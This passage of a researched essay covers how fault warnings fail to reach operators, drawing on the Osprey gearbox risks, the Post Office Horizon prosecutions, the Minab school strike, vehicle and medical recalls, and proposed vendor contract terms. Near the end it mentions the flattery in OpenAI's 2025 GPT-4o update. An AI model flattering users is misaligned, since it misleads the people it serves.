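The gears are only one of the Osprey's unresolved risks. In December 2025 NAVAIR published a review that counted 12 at this level. Six of them had already occurred in flight, 74 times in all, three times with catastrophic results. *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026), a set of slides from the V-22 Joint Program Office, lists 176 safety-related hardware changes since 2006 and another 56 in progress. Crews need to know more about the 56 than the 176, because they have to fly with the hazards that the unfinished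 changes are meant to fix.

### The Post Office and its branches

The Osprey office failed to pass on a warning, but Britain's Post Office went further and prosecuted the people who needed one. From 1999 it required subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran its branches, to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make it up. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

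Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them, but subpostmasters couldn't consult it. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log to the 555 claimants who sued it. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults had repeatedly created false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Horizon had not alerted subpostmasters to such faults.

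Fujitsu told the Post Office about some faults. In 2010 the two organisations discussed one that affected 62 branches. It could remove a discrepancy from a branch's screen while leaving it in the Post Office's central records, so a subpostmaster might believe the accounts balanced when they didn't. The meeting notes warn that news of the fault could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon".

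In October 2010, three days before the trial of a subpostmaster named Seema Misra, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a paper on this fault but didn't disclose it to her defence. The Fujitsu engineer who had written it testified for the prosecution and didn't mention it either. He later told the public inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one behind Misra's alleged losses, so it may not have caused them. But her lawyers were arguing that Horizon could make mistakes, and the paper was proof that it did. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

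Fujitsu kept its log from the branches, and its witness left a known fault out of his evidence. The Post Office knew about at least some of the faults and kept them from subpostmasters and defence lawyers, while its helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had their problem. In the first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data were always accurate.

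The Post Office also had a financial reason to stay quiet. A subpostmaster who knew about a fault could refuse to pay for a shortfall, and the Post Office would then have to bear the loss or investigate it. Fraser removed part of that incentive in an earlier 2019 ruling, which held that the contract made subpostmasters liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. A port that charged its officers for crashed drones would have the same incentive to stay quiet.

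The Post Office has since begun telling branches about known faults. In a 2024 survey for the inquiry, more than half of subpostmasters still reported unexplained discrepancies in the previous year. Some of these may have been counting mistakes, but the known faults evidently don't explain them all.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

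*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The AI was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps military staff select targets.

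According to one poorly sourced account, a US analyst discovered in 2019 that the Minab site was a school and recorded the correction, but in a tool that had no link to the official database from which the Pentagon prepares strikes, so the correction never reached the commanders. If true, this would make Minab a clear case of a lost warning. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), the source for this account, is a forum user's copy of a summary by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of another Bloomberg report.

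Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That doesn't necessarily contradict the reported findings, since a targeting tool can work as designed and still present an outdated record. Only the review could show whether this happened at Minab. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported demands for its release in July, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

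There is also no public evidence that the findings have reached the people who use Maven, though they may have through classified channels. If they haven't, analysts could be working with other outdated records.

The military holds the evidence in this case, and the suppliers may not have it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei didn't know what part, if any, the model had played in the strike. If a model did contribute to a failure like this, its developer couldn't analyse the fault or warn other customers until the buyer shared what it knew.

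### Separate records and no one in charge of the last step

One part of a large organisation may hold a finding that another part needs. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the program office and the services didn't proactively share hazard and accident reports with Osprey units in other services. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint meeting at which crews could compare emergency procedures. A Marine officer told the auditors he had to rely on "underground" contacts. A Navy officer said requests for Air Force information had to pass through both services' safety centres. GAO visited only seven units, so it can't say how common these experiences are.

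Congress tried to improve matters in 2021 by creating a Joint Safety Council, whose tasks include setting common standards for accident data. GAO's findings four years later suggest that better data standards alone are not enough to get warnings to squadrons. The services held a joint Osprey conference in May 2025 but had no formal plans for another when GAO reported.

Even with shared records, somebody has to be responsible for telling the crews. In *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf that nobody was responsible for reviewing efforts to resolve the aircraft's known risks and reporting progress to its users. Half of the 28 unresolved Osprey-specific risks had been open for about nine years or more. The Pentagon accepted GAO's five recommendations, which include assigning these responsibilities, but GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026.

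NAVAIR has made two changes of its own. The first is the signed acknowledgement that commanders gave in December 2024, which proves that they received the warning but not that the pilots did. The second is an annual briefing to users on every open risk, the temporary precautions and the plans for a fix, according to The Air Current's account of the Navy review. Such briefings would have told the squadrons about the 2014 assessment years before the Japan crash. But users would wait six months on average to hear about a new risk, so urgent findings still need their own message. No results are available yet for either change.

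The port authority could assign the last step more easily than the Pentagon, by writing it into the job description of its safety contact.

### Confidential investigations and secrets

After a serious crash, the US military usually holds two investigations. A safety board works in private to prevent the next accident, and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish or sue them. A separate accident board prepares a public report and preserves evidence for lawsuits and discipline. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold confidential statements to safety investigators from the public. This protection makes people more willing to admit mistakes, as it does for pilots who report confidentially to NASA.

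But confidentiality can also hide what the organisation knew. The public report on Gundam 22 refers to earlier gearbox assessments only in general terms. The history of gear failures since 2013 and the makers' 2014 notice became public when Military.com obtained the safety board's report. That history was useful to others because Bell also uses X-53 in some of its other helicopters.

But confidentiality doesn't explain why Osprey crews heard so little before the crash. The 2014 assessment was an engineering document, written nine years before the safety board met. The services can also share safety boards' findings internally, because the findings are meant to prevent accidents. A buyer that copies this system should keep witnesses' statements confidential but tell every operator about the hazard.

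Secrecy about military capabilities calls for a similar separation. In December 2024 NAVAIR told units the exact number of flight hours below which a gearbox needed extra restrictions, but withheld it from the public because an enemy might use it. Crews could follow the rule, and the fleet returned to flight that month. The Minab review probably contains material that the Pentagon can't publish, such as how it collects intelligence. The Pentagon could still tell Maven's users, and perhaps Congress and the public, how old a target's record can get before someone must recheck it.

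### Fear of lawsuits

An Air Force officer told GAO that accident investigations are "a can of worms" in which lawyers can get involved and delay decisions and data. Section 2254(d) of Title 10 of the US Code offers some protection by barring courts from using an accident investigator's opinion about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution arising from it. The board president in the Gundam 22 case openly criticised the program office, which ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot’s decision* calls a rare move. The law may have made that easier, though one report isn't enough to prove it. The protection covers opinions about accidents that have already happened, so it came too late for the crew.

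In July 2013 an outside barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer's failure to mention known faults had put convictions in doubt. On legal advice, the Post Office then started a weekly conference call in which its departments could report problems with Horizon, so that prosecutors would know what they had to disclose. Within weeks, Clarke wrote again because he had heard that somebody had ordered staff to shred the minutes of the call. The manager whom others named as the source of that order told the inquiry he had not given it.

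Clarke told the Post Office that it had a duty to record and keep the information, and that deliberately destroying it could be a crime. The calls continued without subpostmasters. The Post Office had created a central list of faults for its lawyers, but the people using Horizon didn't see such a list until years later.

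## Checking that the warning arrived and worked

To find out whether a warning reached the people at risk and made them safer, a buyer needs figures from the units that use the system. The Post Office's weekly calls about Horizon in 2013 might have satisfied an auditor, even though they didn't include subpostmasters.

### Four measures

- Time to operator: the number of days from the vendor's first credible knowledge of a fault to the operator's receipt of the warning.
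- Share of operators reached: the number of operators who have received the warning, divided by the number who use the affected system.
- Completion rate: the share of affected systems corrected, as for recalls.
- Recurrence: how often the same failure happens after the fix, per flight or per hour, compared with how often it happened before.

The first measure is easy to distort by moving the starting date. If a vendor counts from the day it finished its analysis, it can report a delay of three days when the operator waited three months. Officials can similarly revise target dates for maintenance, so GAO recommended in 2026 that the Pentagon judge the timeliness of Air Force maintenance depots primarily by the original date. The buyer should count a warning's delay from the earliest log, email or complaint that gave the vendor credible information. By that count, nine years passed between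 the Osprey's 2014 gear assessment and the crash of Gundam 22.

### 200 drones in 12 units

Suppose an army has 200 of the harbour drones, spread across 12 units. The vendor emails every unit a notice about calm water and offers a software update. Ten units acknowledge the notice within a week. The units update 150 drones within 14 days and another 35 later, but never update the remaining 15.

| Measure | What the data show | What is missing |
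|---|---|---|
| Time to operator | Ten units replied within 7 days of the notice | When the vendor first knew, and when each operator heard |
| Share of operators reached | 10 of 12 units replied (83%) | How many operators there are, and how many of them heard |
| Completion rate | 75% after 14 days, 92.5% in the end | Why 15 drones never got the update |
| Recurrence | Nothing | Failures and flights before and after the update |

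The vendor's own record may contain only "Notice sent: 12 of 12 units", which is 100% on the first day and stays at 100% however many drones still fly on the old software. The earlier assumptions of two sorties a day per drone and one failure per 2,000 sorties give an estimate of the failures in that time. If units update the 150 drones at a steady pace, each flies on the old software for another seven days on average, while the other 50 fly on it for the full fortnight. That is 150 × 7 + 50 × 14 = 1,750 drone-days, or 3,500 sorties, with about 1.75 expected failures. After that, the 15 drones that never get the update fly a total of 30 sorties a day, so one of them fails about every 67 days.

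These figures hold only if nobody changes how they fly. Pilots who have read the notice may avoid calm water, which makes flying an old drone less dangerous. The greatest risk is therefore from old drones in the two units that have not replied. If all 15 old drones are there, phoning both units could deal with most of the remaining danger. Those units may also be large. If they have 40 drones each, the ten units that replied have only 60% of the fleet.

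The 15 missing drones may have crashed or been scrapped. The formula in NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) subtracts vehicles reported as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable, which would make the completion rate 185 out of 185, or 100%. If the drones are in a storeroom awaiting the next deployment, the rate is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. NHTSA can't verify the numbers that carmakers subtract, and some are probably wrong. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) cites one organisation's finding that records wrongly listed as many as half of the vehicles in transit as unreachable. A drone vendor can check more easily, because a scrapped drone shouldn't be contacting the update server.

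Recurrence takes longer to measure. The 185 updated drones fly 370 sorties a day. After 6,000 sorties without the failure, which takes 16 days, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the old rate of one in 2,000. To show that it has fallen to a tenth of that, the buyer needs 60,000 sorties without the failure, which takes more than five months. But if pilots are still avoiding calm water, these sorties are weak evidence that the new software works. The buyer should use the logs to count flights in which the drone flew over calm water without satellite positioning.

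### How many recalled cars get repaired

American carmakers have to report their recall repairs every quarter, so there are good figures on them. NHTSA's data cover 3,297 recalls by the major manufacturers between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, the makers had repaired 61% of the recalled vehicles. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. The agency's 2026 study gives 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, but the two averages cover different years, so they don't show an improvement.

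Completion rates for individual recalls vary far more, from 0% to 100% in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, which covers recalls whose eighth quarterly report arrived in 2025. Owners of cars up to three years old get about 87% of recalls repaired, partly because they still take their cars to the dealer for servicing. Delay seems to matter too. Makers eventually repair about 80% of the vehicles when a remedy is available within 60 days, but about 50% when it takes a year. Other differences between the recalls may explain some of that gap, but owners who hear about a danger and then can't get it fixed may well lose interest.

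Over-the-air updates avoid much of this trouble. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) cites NHTSA officials as saying that recalls done this way have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. Drones that connect to the vendor's server should benefit too, but a military unit that keeps its drones offline for security still needs someone to install each update.

Much of the evidence on how to raise completion rates comes from the recall of Takata air bags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. The air bags have killed 27 people in the United States. Carmakers eventually repaired almost 80% of the affected vehicles there, after contacting owners at least monthly and offering help such as loan cars and repairs at home.

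| Method | Result reported by NHTSA |
|---|---|
| Letters from state motor vehicle departments | Repair rates two to three times those from makers' notices alone |
| Emails to about 37,000 toll-account holders in Virginia | Completion rates eight to ten times those of other outreach |
| A message sent jointly with an insurer | A completion rate 350% higher than the maker's usual messages achieved |
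| Having the owner's phone number | At some points in a campaign, twice the completion rate |
| A temporary ban in Australia on registering unrepaired cars | 99.9% completion |

I don't expect such large effects elsewhere. A message that works eight times as well as a letter may still persuade only 8% of owners if the letter persuaded 1%. NHTSA also acknowledges a lack of scholarly research on what causes owners to act. In a larger programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them repaired, or about 21%, but some of those owners would have gone to the dealer anyway.

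Still, it makes sense to send a warning through someone the recipient already knows, and to keep contact details current. Canvassers who went door to door in one pilot study found that nearly half of the owner registration information was inaccurate. For the harbour officer, a shift supervisor is probably a better messenger than a vendor she has never dealt with.

People can receive a notice without remembering or understanding it. Interviewers working for the Takata recall's independent monitor found that people who had been sent several notices often couldn't remember any. Many thought the air bag might simply fail to inflate. A buyer who only counts delivered emails would miss both problems.

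Completion rates for single recalls also don't show how many vehicles have at least one unfixed fault. About 16% of ridesharing vehicles had an open recall in August 2022, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023). *More than quarter of taxi or rideshare vehicles in 16 markets* (Overby, 2026) reports that Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, found open recalls on nearly 27% of more than 437,000 taxis and rideshare vehicles in 16 US cities. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

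The same thing can happen in a drone fleet. If a vendor issues ten corrections and each reaches 95% of the drones, about 40% of the fleet could lack at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, if the gaps are independent). The buyer should therefore also ask how many drones flew last night with any safety correction outstanding.

### Checks on medical and military notices

Medical recalls have a routine for finding out whether notices arrived. In an effectiveness check, the maker contacts the hospitals and distributors it supplied to verify that they received the notice and took appropriate action, as FDA's *Methods for Conducting Recall Effectiveness Checks* (1978) explains. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the five levels:

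- Level A: every customer;
- Level B: more than 10% but fewer than all;
- Level C: 10%;
- Level D: 2%;
- Level E: none.

The lower levels make sense only for long customer lists. A level D check covers 2% of customers, which is less than one of 12 army units and only ten of 500 hospitals. If a fifth of the hospitals never received the notice, there is an 11% chance that all ten in the check did (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A drone vendor with a few dozen customers should contact all of them.

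The Code of Federal Regulations also lists what a maker's recall status report should contain: the number of customers notified, the number who replied, the number who didn't, the number of products corrected, and the results of the effectiveness checks. A drone buyer could use this list as a weekly form.

Somebody also has to read the reports. The FDA oversaw 3,934 medical device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). FDA Law Blog's *Recalls* quotes GAO's finding that FDA staff often skip the status reports and in-person audits because they must focus on the most dangerous recalls and on the early stages. CEPR, a Washington think tank, cites the same review as finding that the FDA was late in closing 73.9% of recalls after makers said they had finished.

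Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tells hospitals to act on every field safety notice and let the maker know it arrived (*What are FSNs and FSCAs?* (2025)). Its *Medical Device Alert* (2014) reported that hospitals didn't always pass notices to the right people in time, and that the agency often had to issue reminders because there was too little feedback to show that anyone had acted.

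No completion rate seems to have been published for makers' field safety notices, but figures exist for the health service's own safety alerts in England. In February 2011 MDDUS, a medical defence organisation, reported a patient charity's finding that half of NHS trusts had missed the deadline for at least one alert, and about 45 had missed it for five or more. NHS England's *Data on patient safety alert compliance* could not report until October 2022 that trusts had signed off every alert issued up to October 2019.

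Those signatures may also be wrong. The same charity, AvMA, found that some trusts declared themselves compliant, then withdrew the claim after a new audit or another patient safety incident. For AI, an inspector may need to check a setting instead of a signature. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that rules out prostate cancer but misses more cases under one scanner protocol. The hospital might switch off that function for scans made under that protocol and send them to a radiologist, which an inspector can verify.

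Hospitals can also miss a notice without knowing it. A Scottish incident centre publishes a list of the notices it hears about and asks anyone who should have received one but didn't to contact the supplier (IHEEM, *Incident Reporting & Investigation Centre*). A drone vendor could get much of this benefit by numbering its notices, because an officer who has numbers 14 and 16 would know to ask for 15.

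Military data are scarcer. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Time Compliance Technical Order Process* (2023) sets out how the service manages these orders, but the Air Force doesn't appear to publish how many aircraft comply on time. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Air Force Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2024) examined a related problem, but the 265 defective parts it reviewed, from 15 weapon systems, weren't a statistical sample, so the results can't give a rate for the whole service. A buyer who wants compliance figures for its own units will probably have to collect them.

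### Tests a buyer can run

The simplest test is to ask operators what was in the last notice. An inspector can visit during a night shift, choose names at random from the rota, and ask which drones have the fault, what triggers it and what to do. If 14 of 20 officers answer correctly, the best estimate for all officers is 70%, though the true share could be from about 46% to 88%. Each interview takes a few minutes. Officers may worry that a wrong answer will count against them, so the inspector shouldn't record names. The Takata interviews were a similar exercise with car owners.

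A buyer can also trace one known failure through the records. The buyer's inspector picks a crash from a unit's own files and asks the unit, the program office and the vendor for every dated message about it. Putting the messages in date order shows where the finding was delayed longest. This might take two or three days. The vendor or a military safety board may object that its investigation is confidential, but the inspector needs only dates and recipients, not witness statements. Crash investigators already do this, though usually after people have died, as the NTSB did for the MD-11's bearings.

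Comparing the vendor's list of mishaps with the units' own can help estimate how many are missing from both. The two sides first have to agree on what counts as a mishap; such an agreement would have avoided much of the confusion over the V-BAT. They then match the records by date and serial number. Suppose the vendor lists 10 mishaps, the units list 12, and 6 are on both lists. The units' list contains 6 of the vendor's 10, so it probably contains about 60% of all mishaps, which puts the total at about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing from both.

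Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a mishap more likely to be on the other. Serious crashes tend to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. Small numbers also make it unreliable. Boeing listed seven failures of the MD-11's bearings and the FAA listed four, with two on both lists. That gives an estimate of 14, but the NTSB found ten. Still, anyone who had compared the two lists before the crash would have seen that each was badly incomplete. The comparison takes perhaps a day if both sides record serial numbers. A vendor may fear that a higher count will reduce its sales, so it and the buyer should agree beforehand how the buyer will use the result.

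The last test is a drill notice. The vendor sends a message clearly marked as a drill and asks each operator to reply with a code word from its final line. Sending it on a Friday evening will show whether the system works outside office hours. The replies show how quickly a message travels and how many operators it reaches before a real fault occurs, but they can't show whether the vendor would admit one. The US government also runs drills of its emergency phone alerts, and food companies run mock recalls. The main objection is that drills give officers more messages to read, so twice a year is probably enough.

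### Terms to put in the contract

A port or an army could add these four terms to its next contract:

Within 72 hours of receiving credible information about a fault that could injure someone or destroy the system, the vendor will notify the contracting officer and the safety contact and deputy of every unit listed in Annex A. Each unit will reply within three days, stating how many operators it has briefed and how many it has not. The vendor will phone any unit that does not reply and, on the seventh day, send the buyer a list of units that have not replied. The vendor will keep the raw logs of every mishap for five years. Within five working days of a request, it will give the buyer those logs, the means to read them and its failure analysis, including provisional conclusions. The buyer may share them with an independent laboratory that agrees to keep them confidential. Before each update,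 the vendor will give operators a note listing every change in the system's behaviour that it intended or found in testing, and any new weakness it knows of.

| Term | Main cost | Likely objection | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice | Keeping the contact list current | Units may ground equipment because of an unchecked report | Yes, for US government vehicles |
| Acknowledgement | A few minutes per unit, plus calls to silent ones | Signing becomes a routine | Yes, for medical devices |
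| Logs and failure analysis | Storage, engineers' time and probably a higher price | Trade secrets, military secrets and lawsuits | In part, through data rights in US defence contracts |
| Release notes | Testing and describing each version | Nobody can foresee every change in learned software | In part: OpenAI promised something similar for ChatGPT; the term for drones is a proposal |

The example of direct notice comes from the General Services Administration, which leases more than 227,000 vehicles to federal agencies. For recalls that include instructions not to drive a car or to park it outside, the administration contacts the agencies' fleet managers itself, according to GAO. The managers still have to tell the drivers. The first term goes further by naming a contact in each unit, and the second calls for a count of the operators that person has briefed.

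The third term will probably be the hardest to negotiate. A vendor could reasonably ask that only the laboratory see its source code. It might also write its analyses less candidly if it expects customers to read the drafts. I would give up access to early drafts before giving up the raw logs, because another engineer can reanalyse the logs.

The objection to the fourth term is partly right, so the term covers only changes that the vendor intended or found in testing. A release note under the term could still have missed the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery, but it would at least have alerted users to watch for differences.

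Buyers also have to use the rights they negotiate. The Air Force had a warranty on parts for its C-130J transport aircraft but didn't seek restitution for 45 defective ones worth $5.9 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reports that staff had no effective way to track the parts and didn't fully understand the warranty's terms. The port could avoid this by asking for the log of an ordinary flight in the first month of the contract. It could then fix any problems, such as a six-week wait or a file that nobody at the port can open, before it needs the log of a crash.
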